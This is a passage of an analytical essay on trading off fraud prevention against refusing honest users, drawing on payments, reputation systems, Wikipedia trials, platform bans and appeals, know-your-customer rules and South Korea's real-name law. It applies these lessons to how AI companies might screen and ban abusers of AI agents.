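Stopping more fraud usually means refusing more honest payments, which the industry calls *false declines*. Good independent figures are scarce here too. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the previous year. The paper's own test is better evidence. On 1.85 million card transactions from a large bank, a model that made more use of each card's history produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system, so much of the inconvenience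 to honest customers was avoidable.

Even a good system has to stop adding checks at some point, as the writer Patrick McKenzie argued in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022). A business could eliminate fraud by demanding so much proof that hardly anyone would buy from it, but the lost sales would cost more than the fraud.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a shop buys goods for €90 and sells them for €100. It gets 10,000 orders, 100 of them made with stolen cards, and loses the goods whenever it accepts one of those 100.

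| Screening | Honest orders refused | Frauds accepted | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | €90,000 |
| Moderate | 100 | 30 | €95,300 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 5 | €88,550 |
| Refuse every order | 9,900 | 0 | €0 |

Moderate screening is the most profitable, and strict screening is less profitable than no screening. Compared with moderate screening, strict screening stops another 25 frauds, saving €2,250, but turns away another 900 honest customers, who would have brought in €9,000.

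This argument's weakness is that the best level of fraud for the shop may be too high for everyone else. The owner of a stolen card has to spend time dealing with the fraud, and the thief may use the proceeds for worse crimes. If each accepted fraud did more than €270 of harm to people outside the shop, strict screening would be the better choice. That level of harm would still not justify refusing every order.

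The European limits follow the same principle, since even the strictest one allows some fraud. But they give providers an incentive to refuse too many payments. Providers that use the exemptions must record fraud, average payment sizes and how often they use each exemption, but not how many honest payments they refuse. A provider close to its limit can therefore lower its fraud rate by refusing doubtful payments, and the official figures won't show how many of those were honest.

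### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful idea is to let a company relax its checks while its results are good. A refund agent might be allowed to file claims of up to €50 without a receipt as long as false claims make up less than 1% of the total value, and lose that permission after two quarters above that limit. The designer wouldn't have to know the fraud rate in advance. But shops would have to report the false claims they find, and somebody independent would have to check the figures, because the agent's maker would benefit from a low number. The maker should also pay for false claims that get through when it skips the receipt, because otherwise shops would bear the risk of a convenience that benefits the maker's customers.

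Agents could also ask for approvals that work like the payment code, which is valid for only one amount and one payee. Before filing, the refund agent would show the customer the shop, the amount and the defect, and her approval would lapse if any of these changed. This is harder when the agent makes choices on its own. Someone who asks an agent to find and book the cheapest flight can't approve the airline and price until the agent has found them. She could approve a budget in advance, but that gives the agent, or anyone who hijacks it, more room to do something she didn't want. Delaying any increase in the budget would limit the damage.

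The success of authentication doesn't carry over so easily to AI agents. In more than 90% of card fraud by value, a criminal gives the payment order in place of the customer. The real customer wants the check to work and will usually report a theft. Authentication can also protect an AI account from a thief, but the worst-case principal owns the account and would pass the check.

Mistakes in payment checks are also tolerable because losses can be measured in money, victims usually report them quickly, limits cap their size, and somebody can refund them. Other harms that agents could help cause differ widely on these points.

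| Harm | Measurable in money? | Reported quickly? | Capped? | Refundable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card payment | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| False refund claim | Yes | Only if the shop notices | Yes | Usually |
| Flood of valid complaints | Partly | Yes | Only if the office sets a limit | No |
| Sexualised picture of a real person | Poorly | Only if she finds out | No | No |
| Help with a dangerous virus | No | Possibly years later | No | No |

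Most methods for preventing payment fraud also work on false refund claims, because the claims are similar enough to payments. But it would be absurd to wait six months for evidence of a problem when the risk is a virus.

The sexualised picture is a harder case. A company could lose permission to offer image editing if it received too many complaints, but many victims never learn that the picture exists. Bank customers, by contrast, have a statement that lists every payment and a strong reason to read it. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, so a company could keep its permission by hiding the complaint form.

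## Can reputation separate honest principals from exploiters?

A bank can refund a doubtful payment before investigating because it knows where its customer lives. Most online services know only an account name, but they can still discourage cheating by recording each account's behavior and treating the account accordingly, as long as the person behind it wants to keep using it.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains this with a game. Players in a large group are repeatedly paired at random. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Before choosing, each player can look up the other's record.

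With permanent names, one mild rule keeps everybody honest: cooperate unless the other person broke the rule last time. Someone who cheats gains one extra point, but at his next meeting he has to cooperate while the other person cheats him. He gets −1 instead of 1 there, which leaves him worse off overall, and his record is then clean. This deters cheating without bans or long-lasting penalties, but only if the cheater expects another meeting and turns up to it under the same name.

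### Why free names make newcomers suspect

If an exploiter can freely take a new name, he cheats, registers again, and the next person treats him as an innocent newcomer. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group threw her out, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse. That group threw her out too, and in the next one she claimed to be dying of AIDS.

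In the game, the group can stop this by letting established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. Suppose people stay for ten meetings on average, and established members cheat newcomers 58% of the time. A newcomer's first meeting is then worth about −0.05 points on average, while each of an established member's meetings is worth 1.06. Someone who cheats and comes back under a new name gives up the difference, 1.11 points. He has a one-in-ten chance of leaving before his next meeting anyway, so his expected loss is one point, which cancels what he gained by cheating.

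Newcomers who have done nothing wrong also bear the dues, which lower the group's total payoff. Each time an established member cheats a newcomer, the pair earn 1 point between them instead of 2. If newcomers replace a share *α* of the group after each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*).

| Average stay | How often members must cheat newcomers | Share of the total value lost |
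|---|---|---|
| 4 meetings | 76% | 14% |
| 10 meetings | 58% | 5% |
| 100 meetings | 51% | 0.5% |

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes or act out of malice, no stable arrangement does significantly better than this. Established members must do better than newcomers, or everyone would cheat and start again as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to pass value from newcomers to members. Trusting newcomers except just after a member has cheated wouldn't help much in a large group, because somebody slips up in almost every round and the group would soon be distrusting newcomers almost all the time.

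For an AI service, this means that opening a new account has to cost an abuser at least as much as he can gain before the service catches him. If the refund agent files a €50 claim for a new account without checking it, a free account is worth up to €50 to a fraudster. The service can raise the cost of a new account by requiring a deposit, or lower the gain by paying new customers only after the shop has confirmed the claim. But the kettle owner may use the agent only once in her life, and she would then face the deposit or the wait without ever benefiting from an established reputation.

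Friedman and Resnick look at two ways to avoid the waste. The first is an entry fee, which only transfers money. But people differ in how much a fee matters to them. Suppose membership is worth about 10 points over its life, and rich members feel a fee only a hundredth as strongly as poor members do. The fee would have to be over 100 to stop a rich member from cheating for one extra point, and no poor member would pay that.

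The other is a name that nobody can replace. An intermediary gives each person only one name per community, so a group can expel someone for good. Members can still keep their real identities from the group. Friedman and Resnick also describe a way to hide the name from the intermediary, which works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature copies onto a letter the signer never sees. The intermediary still has to know that each applicant is a different person, usually by checking government ID.

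### What a good name is worth on eBay

Buyers on eBay do treat new sellers somewhat less favorably than established ones. For *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues worked with John Swanson, a dealer in old postcards with positive ratings from more than 2,000 people and one negative. He prepared matched pairs of lots, and a random draw decided which lot of each pair he would sell under his own name and which under one of seven new accounts he also ran. Service and delivery were the same for both.

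Across 198 pairs of lots, the seller sold 63% under his established name and 56% under the new ones. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more when he used the established name, though the true premium could be close to zero or as high as about 17%.

Even at 8.1%, the dues look too low to deter fraud by themselves. On a $10 lot, a new seller gives up about 80 cents. A cheat who kept a buyer's $10 and opened a new account would need about a dozen discounted sales to lose as much as he took, not counting the lots he failed to sell.

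Buyers also ignored warnings. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings for goods that didn't match the description. Over 35 more pairs, they found no effect on what buyers would pay. The sample was small, but buyers had reason to heed the ratings. In eBay's records from one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record got a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for those with exactly one previous complaint. A company can't count on other users to read the record and react.

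### Making newcomers wait

English Wikipedia tested a restriction on newcomers that it could enforce. From September 2017 to March 2018, new users could create an article directly only once their account was four days old and had made ten edits. Until then, they could edit existing articles or write a draft for volunteers to review.

In *Post-trial Research Report*, Warncke-Wang (2018) compared the trial's first two months with earlier years. People still opened about 5,000 accounts a day, and the newcomers were as active as before. Reviewers deleted significantly fewer articles, mainly because fewer advertisements and other unsuitable pages appeared. But some of the work moved to draft review. According to the project's research page, *Autoconfirmed article creation trial*, users submitted 137 drafts a day for review, compared with about 54 expected from past trends. The draft reviewers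 fell behind, and only about 1.2% of all drafts became articles.

The trial had no control group and couldn't show who had given up. Earlier counts suggested that brand-new users had been creating 50 to 100 articles a day that were good enough to keep. The encyclopedia's overall growth didn't fall measurably, but some people who knew about neglected subjects may have left without writing anything. Kudpung, an administrator who had argued for the restriction, wrote in *ACTRIAL wrap-up* (2018) that reviewers noticed a large increase in bad new pages when the trial ended. Editors then made the restriction permanent with 88.8% support, according to Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost (2018).

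A broader requirement did more damage elsewhere. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis that had let anyone edit and then suddenly required an account. All were on Wikia, a commercial host. The study compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after. The table gives the estimates for a typical wiki.

| Per week | Before | After | Change |
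|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The wiki got rid of 34 bad edits a week and lost 208 good ones. Undoing vandalism also counts as an edit, so up to 34 of the lost good edits may have been repairs that were no longer needed. The wiki still lost at least five good edits for every bad one it got rid of, a poor exchange on a site where anyone can undo a bad edit in seconds. Even members who already had accounts made about a third fewer good edits. Hill and Shaw think strangers' contributions had given the regulars something to respond to.

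The wikis chose to make the change, and some may have done so during a burst of vandalism that would have passed anyway. That timing would exaggerate the benefit more than the loss. Effects also varied widely, and about a third of the wikis had more good edits afterwards.

Wikipedia restricted only the action that newcomers most often abused, while the other wikis restricted every action. The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that the narrower rule is better, because the two studies used different methods on different sites. A refund agent could let a new account file a first claim for a kettle immediately, but make it wait before filing a tenth claim.

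### One person, sixty accounts

Waiting periods are weak against Sybil accounts because many accounts can wait at the same time. Suppose the refund service allows new accounts one claim a month, and five after three months without trouble. The man with three hundred false claims opens 60 accounts in January, leaves them alone until April and then files five claims from each. If each account also had to make a $20 purchase, the 60 accounts would cost him $1,200. The effort required also used to grow with the number of accounts, but an AI agent could make ten small edits from each of 60 accounts in an afternoon.

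The computer scientist John Douceur, who introduced the term "Sybil attack" in 2002, showed that a system can't reliably prevent such attacks unless a central authority vouches that each account belongs to a different party. A careful operator can also hide the links between accounts. In the eBay experiment, Swanson gave each of his seven new accounts its own email address and page design, and no bidder told him they had noticed a connection.

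Sybil accounts can also rate each other. The negative ratings in the second eBay experiment came from fictitious buyers the researchers had set up. eBay slowed fake ratings by accepting ratings only from people who had completed a sale and by counting each rater once, but a fraudster can use one account to buy from another.

### Reputations that someone buys, steals or spends

An account's record describes its past owner's conduct, but the account may since have been sold or stolen. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Steven Tadelis in which resale helps, because people who plan to leave keep behaving well so that they can sell their good name. But the buyer may want that name in order to cheat, and AI accounts already have a resale market. When a thief takes over an account, its honest owner also gets blamed for what the thief does. A sudden change of device or behaviour should therefore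 suspend an account's privileges until the owner confirms her identity, without adding to her record of offences.

An attacker can also earn a reputation rather than buy or steal one, as happened with XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. In 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to the program's maintainer, an overworked volunteer. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control, and he gradually did. In early 2024, after more than two years of mostly sound work, Jia Tan released versions with a hidden back door that could have let its makers into a vast number of servers. Before it had reached most systems, a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, discovered it by chance after noticing that logins took half a second too long.

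Jia Tan had contributed more work than any screening rule would require. A good reputation restrains its owner only if they would lose more by damaging it than they would gain from a betrayal. Resnick and colleagues make this point in explaining why a good reputation has to earn a premium. Two years of volunteer work is a small sacrifice for access to that many servers. The same applies on a smaller scale to a customer who makes twelve honest purchases and then a false claim for a €2,000 laptop.

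A service can limit exploitation by restricting what a good reputation allows an account to do. If an established account is worth €200 to its owner, a refund agent might file claims of up to €200 based on the account's record and ask for evidence for larger ones. Some permissions shouldn't depend on a record. A user's history of ordinary questions reveals very little about why they now want help with a virus, and in software, a second person can review each release no matter how trusted the developer is.

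### Trusted for the wrong reasons

A company can also grant trust because a user is important to it. Meta's cross-check programme gave extra review to posts by politicians, celebrities, journalists and business partners. When Meta's first check found that one of these posts broke the rules, it usually stayed up until more staff had reviewed it. There was a reasonable case for this, because Meta made so many moderation decisions that even a small error rate meant many mistakes, and wrongly deleting a journalist's report can do more harm than wrongly deleting a holiday photo.

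Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, examined the programme in 2022. It found that the further review took more than five days on average, long enough for a harmful post to reach most of its audience. It concluded that the programme served Meta's business interests more than the human-rights aims the company had claimed for it. Among other changes, the Board wanted Meta to hide severe violations during the review and to stop protecting commercially important users who kept breaking the rules.

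The list ranked users by how much trouble a mistake would cause Meta, not by how likely they were to do harm. An AI company could easily rank its largest customers the same way. A firm that pays to file a million refund claims a month has no more right to file made-up ones than the man with forty shops on his list, and it can do far more damage.

### Warnings, strikes and bans

Most platforms respond to offences with a warning first, then strikes or temporary limits, and finally a ban. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found similar graduated penalties in long-lived communities that share fisheries and irrigation systems.

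The main reason to go slowly is that the service makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of its honest customers each month, at random. If one flag leads to a ban, about 11% of them lose their accounts within a year, compared with about 0.02% if a ban takes three flags in a year.

In practice, though, a filter tends to repeat its mistakes on the same person's work. A toxicologist whose normal work has a 30% chance of setting off the filter each month has about a 75% chance of collecting three flags in a year. A three-flag threshold doesn't protect her, so someone has to review the first flag and correct it.

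Strikes also work poorly when accounts are free. If the third offence brings a ban, every new account allows two offences with almost no penalty. Nor can any penalty leave a user worse off than opening a new account would. A fraudster limited to one claim a year will switch to a new account that allows one a month. An honest customer under the same limit may accept it to keep her purchase history. Temporary limits therefore work best on people who value their account.

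### How often appeals succeed

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, social media users can challenge a platform's decision, first with the platform itself and then with an independent body. These challenges often succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed. The rate may be rising. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of 45.3 million complaints. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that independent bodies overturned platforms in 52% of the disputes they resolved, though they had reviewed only about 1,800.

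People who think they are in the right are more likely to appeal, so these rates don't mean that platforms get a third of all their decisions wrong. Most of the decisions are also about single posts, and a ban affects the user much more than the removal of one post.

Anthropic publishes figures for bans. The table combines Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, with its January edition, the 2025 edition and the earlier *Platform Security* (2025). The appeals figures for late 2025 are Anthropic's data as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost AI accounts.

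| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Either Anthropic's bans became less accurate or its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes, and the totals don't show which.

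They leave the number of wrongly banned users very uncertain too. Users appealed only 3.5% of the account bans in early 2026. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, there would be 42,000 of them. If the users who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would be 1.2 million. The second figure is probably far too high, since someone who loses fifty Sybil accounts has little reason to contest each ban. A company could get a much better estimate by having staff review a random sample of all bans.

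### If the ban is a mistake

A user whose Claude account has been disabled can still log in and fill out an appeal form. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* promises a reply as soon as possible but sets no deadline, and warns that replies are taking longer than usual. She can delete the account and usually export her data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on what it thinks she did. She can also request a review if Anthropic has put her whole organisation on hold. A user who has only received a warning can dispute it by email.

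If the form fails, she has few other options. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that only some parts of Claude.ai fall under the Act, so the Act's appeal rights may not cover her case. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not about AI services, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

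Even social media users struggle to get a ban reviewed from outside. Appeals Centre Europe complains that in most suspension cases the platforms don't give it the content it needs to reach a decision. MyJoyOnline reported in 2026 that Meta had provided that content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. More than 500 people had told the BBC they couldn't appeal or reach anyone at Meta, and some depended on their accounts for their business. Meta often lifted the bans when the BBC asked about individual cases, but that helps only people whose cases a journalist takes up.

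An AI company could improve on this with fairly little effort. It could tell the user which rule she broke and roughly when, give her a date for the answer to her appeal, and have someone who didn't make the first decision read it. More detail would help honest users explain themselves, but it would also teach abusers what triggered the ban. If the ban was for a false refund claim, naming the claim would tell abusers little. If it was for a request about weapons, the company has better reason to withhold details, so it has more need of an outside reviewer who can see the evidence in confidence.

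For now, her most practical remedy is to take her work to another company.

### Should AI companies share their bans?

A shared blacklist would take that remedy away from both abusers and her. Friedman and Resnick suggest that a collection of support groups could treat itself as one community, so that a person expelled from one group couldn't simply join the next. AI companies have the same problem with people who move between them, and each company sees only part of what such a person does.

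Suppose each person uses four AI companies' services, with the same name at each. In a year, each company independently bans 0.1% of honest users and half of all abusers.

| Rule | Honest users shut out of all four, per million | Abusers shut out of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Each company keeps its own list | Almost none | 6% |
| One ban counts everywhere | About 4,000 | 94% |
| Two bans count everywhere | About 6 | 69% |

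Requiring two bans is a good compromise only if the companies make different mistakes. The toxicologist's questions may set off every company's filter, and then the second ban would not confirm the first. Companies might also ban someone partly because another company already had.

The abusers' column is also optimistic, because it assumes that abusers keep the same names. A list of banned email addresses would mostly catch people who never thought of hiding. For a ban to work, the companies would have to check every user's identity and tell each other who had been banned and why. But some people have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate. Friedman and Resnick mention whistleblowers, dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses, any of whom may have asked a chatbot about their situation.

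A portable *good* reputation seems gentler. The kettle owner could skip the newcomer's dues by showing the refund service a certificate that she had used another company's agent for five years without trouble. With single-use names and sealed signatures, she could do this without revealing who she was. But if most honest users carried such a certificate, services would begin to suspect anyone who didn't. In Friedman and Resnick's version, members cheat everybody who lacks a permanent name, so in practice nobody can refuse one. A reputation that ten companies accept also gives an exploiter a reason to build it up and then betray all ten at once.

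Companies can share evidence of abuse with much less risk to the people involved. If one refund service finds the same photo of a cracked kettle in forty claims, it can send the photo's digital fingerprint to other services. They can then question any new claim that uses the photo, whatever name is on the account, without affecting customers who submit their own photos.

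## How much protection does identity verification give?

A ban only works on people who can't come back under another name, so many services want to know who is behind each account. Banks have tried to find this out for decades. Their know-your-customer rules cover three tasks that people often confuse.

An *identity check* establishes who someone is, for example by comparing a passport with a live video of the person holding it. A *purpose check* tests whether the person's reason for wanting the service is credible, for example by asking a laboratory whether it employs them. *Monitoring* means tracking what they do once they have access. Each of these measures works against different abusers.

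| Abuser | Identity check | Purpose check | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man filing 300 false claims from sixty accounts | Makes the accounts expensive | Little use | Usually catches him |
| A customer making one false claim in her own name | May deter her | Little use | Rarely catches her |
| A stranger posing as a vaccine researcher | Stops him if he is afraid to give his name | Usually stops him | Probably too late |
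| A real researcher planning an attack | Little use | Little use | May catch her in time |

Identity checks help by making abusers easier to punish and new accounts more expensive, but passing one is no evidence of good intentions. Suppose a refund service allows each account five claims of €50 a month. A fraudster with sixty free accounts can take €15,000 a month. If every account needs a different person's ID, and he can borrow each ID for €100, he pays €6,000 and still makes €9,000 in the first month. If new accounts can file only one claim a month, he takes €3,000 a month and must escape detection for two months to break even. Identity checks therefore work much better when new accounts have low limits.

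For the most dangerous requests, even a good purpose check may not be enough. In the earlier example, detailed help with making a virus more contagious was worth giving only if fewer than about one request in a million was malicious. If a company offered this help only to 10,000 researchers whose laboratories vouched for them, and each asked once, it would have to be about 99% sure that none of them was planning an attack. The check makes an attack less likely by excluding impostors, but it also excludes the many honest people who were just curious, so the share of attackers among the remaining users may not fall much.

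### The risk-based approach

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the world's standards against money laundering, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. Under them, a bank has to identify its customer and, if the customer is a company, the *beneficial owner*, the person who really owns or controls it. The bank also has to understand what the customer wants the account for and keep checking that the payments fit that purpose.

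Under FATF's *risk-based approach*, the bank puts more effort into checking riskier customers. A pensioner opening a small savings account might only have to show her ID. A company registered in one country, owned from another and planning large transfers to a third should have to explain its business and where its money comes from. This is the same idea as a step-up check, and it depends on someone noticing the risk and then looking more closely.

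FATF's own leaders have doubted that this happens. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes FATF's then president complaining that most banks and companies "take a basic tick-box approach", checking that customers have filled in the forms correctly instead of looking for real risks.

### Shopping for an untraceable company

In a field experiment reported in *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms apply the rules. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, all of which set up companies for clients. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who each wanted a *shell company*, which exists legally but has no real business of its own. Most shell companies have lawful uses, such as holding property, but criminals can hide behind one if nobody can trace its owner.

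Every consultant gave common reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly varied other details. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government purchasing. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Other versions offered extra money for confidentiality or mentioned the legal penalties for breaking the rules.

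To comply fully, a firm had to ask for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any. The table excludes the experiment's separate American sample. Its last column gives the researchers' "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to email to get an offer of an untraceable company.

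| Customer | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Refused | No reply | Emails per untraceable company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% | 12 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% | 11 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% | 18 |
| Offered extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% | 17 |
| Mentioned penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% | 13 |

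A customer who appeared to be a corrupt official could get an untraceable company as easily as the Swede. Fewer firms asked him for certified ID, mostly because fewer replied. About a third of the firms that replied asked for it, whether the customer was the official or the Swede. The customer with signs of terrorist financing had to send about six more emails, which would delay someone with an AI agent by a few seconds. An honest Lebanese consultant to charities would face the same extra caution, because he would look exactly the same to the firms.

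Firms in the United States did particularly badly. Of the American firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only ten of the 1,722 American firms met the full standard. But offers without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails when the customer mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the rules. Mentioning FATF made little difference. American firms probably took their own tax authority more seriously than a body many of them may not have heard of.

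Firms in tax havens followed the rules much better than those in rich countries. Customers would need to approach more than 25 firms in a tax haven to get an untraceable company, but only about ten in rich OECD countries. Sharman (2014) found almost no relationship between how well firms complied and their country's FATF rating. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman's summary of the research, concludes that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit the firms. A rule requiring AI companies to verify users would probably also need someone to test whether they comply, for instance with invented customers.

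These results come from emails, and the researchers didn't buy any companies. Some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale, although the researchers followed up when a reply didn't mention ID. They also sent a harmless question to firms that had never answered. The vast majority still didn't reply, which means that few of them had been ignoring the earlier emails because the customer seemed suspicious.

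The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on company ownership. Findley and colleagues report that offers without ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, while requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds covered different sets of firms, so compliance may not have declined, but there is no sign that it improved. Public registers of owners, a popular reform, often had no way of checking what people entered, and the British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven".

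### Would banks be more careful?

Banks face closer supervision than firms that sell shell companies, so the researchers tested banks next. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they registered 12 real shell companies in places with different reputations, from New Zealand to the Seychelles. They then approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries that help companies get accounts.

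Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, except that signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered emails. The banks weren't chasing profitable customers either, since they treated companies claiming revenue of $500,000 and $30 million the same. The researchers think banks may simply follow routines.

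When banks did react to risk, they tended to accept or reject the customer outright instead of investigating, which is nearly the opposite of the risk-based approach. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that they had to identify the beneficial owner, so a hired representative could have sent his own passport.

### Does seizing so little money mean the rules fail?

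The best-known criticism of these rules is that they catch hardly any criminal money. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, and that the rules cost banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, or more than $100 for every dollar intercepted.

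Pol acknowledges that the data are poor. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite other estimates of the share caught, from 0.2% to 1.1%. Levi, Reuter and Halliday argue in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* that no credible estimate of the total amount laundered exists. The share caught is very probably small, but nobody can say whether it is growing.

A more serious objection is that the seized share leaves out deterrence. Judge and Kashyap point out that a perfect system would seize almost nothing, because few people would try to launder money. Large seizures might also come from a useless system if crime were common enough.

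The rules can also hurt criminals without seizing anything, by making them pay more to move their money. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a blog post, gives an example from Dutch police investigations of six cash-smuggling operations. Drug traffickers sent money from the Netherlands to Colombia by changing it into €500 notes and having couriers carry it in suitcases, typically €300,000 at a time. The couriers, tickets, losses and brokers' profits cost 10% to 15% of the money, while a bank transfer would have cost about 0.5%.

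If the rules made criminals pay an extra 10% of the amount moved on a tenth of Pol's $3 trillion, they would pay $30 billion more a year, ten times as much as authorities intercept. But we can't tell from six cases how many traffickers have to use couriers, and one of the blog's readers objected that the fees go to other criminals. Criminals can also spend some of their cash without laundering it.

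In *The Economics of Crime and Money Laundering*, Ferwerda (2008) looked for evidence of deterrence in crime statistics from a group of mostly European countries. Of four policy areas, international cooperation mattered most for reducing crime. This is weak evidence that the rules themselves deter crime, because countries that cooperate well may also have better police.

Identity records also help investigators after a crime. Judge and Kashyap cite a survey of six American agencies in which 72% of respondents had used banks' reports in existing investigations. But these reports depend on monitoring as well as on names. Their number grew from about 60,000 in 1996 to 3.6 million in 2022. Some of this growth may reflect more fraud or better detection, and some may come from banks reporting anything doubtful to protect themselves. An AI company that faced penalties for missed abuse would have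 the same incentive to report too much.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried identity checks against a much less harmful kind of abuse. In July 2007, it began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reported that the law had support from both main parties after several celebrities killed themselves, allegedly because of malicious comments. Most sites checked a user's name and national registration number with a credit agency. Users didn't have to show their names publicly, but the authorities could identify them.

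The rule covered 35 websites in 2007. By 2010, after the government had lowered the threshold to 100,000 users a day, it covered 167.

The law had at most a modest effect on abuse. Poynter (2012) cites a study by the country's communications regulator in which malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. But in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim used the law as a natural experiment and found a significant overall fall in uninhibited behaviour.

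*An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (2010) may help explain the difference. It compared posts on one popular site before and after the rule. Insults and swearing became less common in replies but not in the posts that started discussions. Most of the drop was in abusive replies to abusive posts, while abusive replies to civil posts were as common as before. The rule seems to have discouraged people from joining a fight more than from starting one. People also posted less and deleted more, and some of what disappeared was presumably harmless. The study had no comparison site, so other changes may have contributed.

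Real-name checks may matter more when people lie for money. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese investment sites that introduced these checks at different times. The quality of information improved on the site that started first. Someone who spreads a false stock tip has planned it and could lose money or be punished if the authorities identify him, so he may be easier to deter than an angry commenter. A refund fraudster is in a similar position.

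In July 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two online services in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. Websites there had often collected registration numbers for their own purposes, but the identity verification law gave them another reason to keep such valuable data. It required them to store each user's details for as long as the user's post stayed up and for six months afterward.

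The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It accepted the aim as legitimate but saw no evidence that abusive posts had fallen significantly. Police could often trace offenders through their internet addresses anyway, and users could escape the rule by moving to foreign sites. Overseas Koreans and foreigners without a registration number couldn't post at all. The court objected that the law treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers", and held that a few abusers didn't justify restricting the lawful speech of everyone else.

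Here the court directly rejected Hume's maxim, at least for speech, but it didn't reject identity checks everywhere. In 2022, it upheld them on public institutions' message boards by five votes to four, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. A rule that covers a few official sites still lets people speak anonymously in many other places.

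### Verifying developers instead of users

Another option is to verify the much smaller group of people who supply risky tools. In August 2025, Google announced that most Android phones would accept only apps from developers who had verified their identity, even if users downloaded them from outside Google's store. It planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend the rule worldwide from 2027.

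Google compared verifying developers' identities to an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the search of a passenger's bags. Verification establishes who made an app but not whether the app is safe. Its purpose is to stop a developer from returning under a new name the day after their malicious app is blocked.

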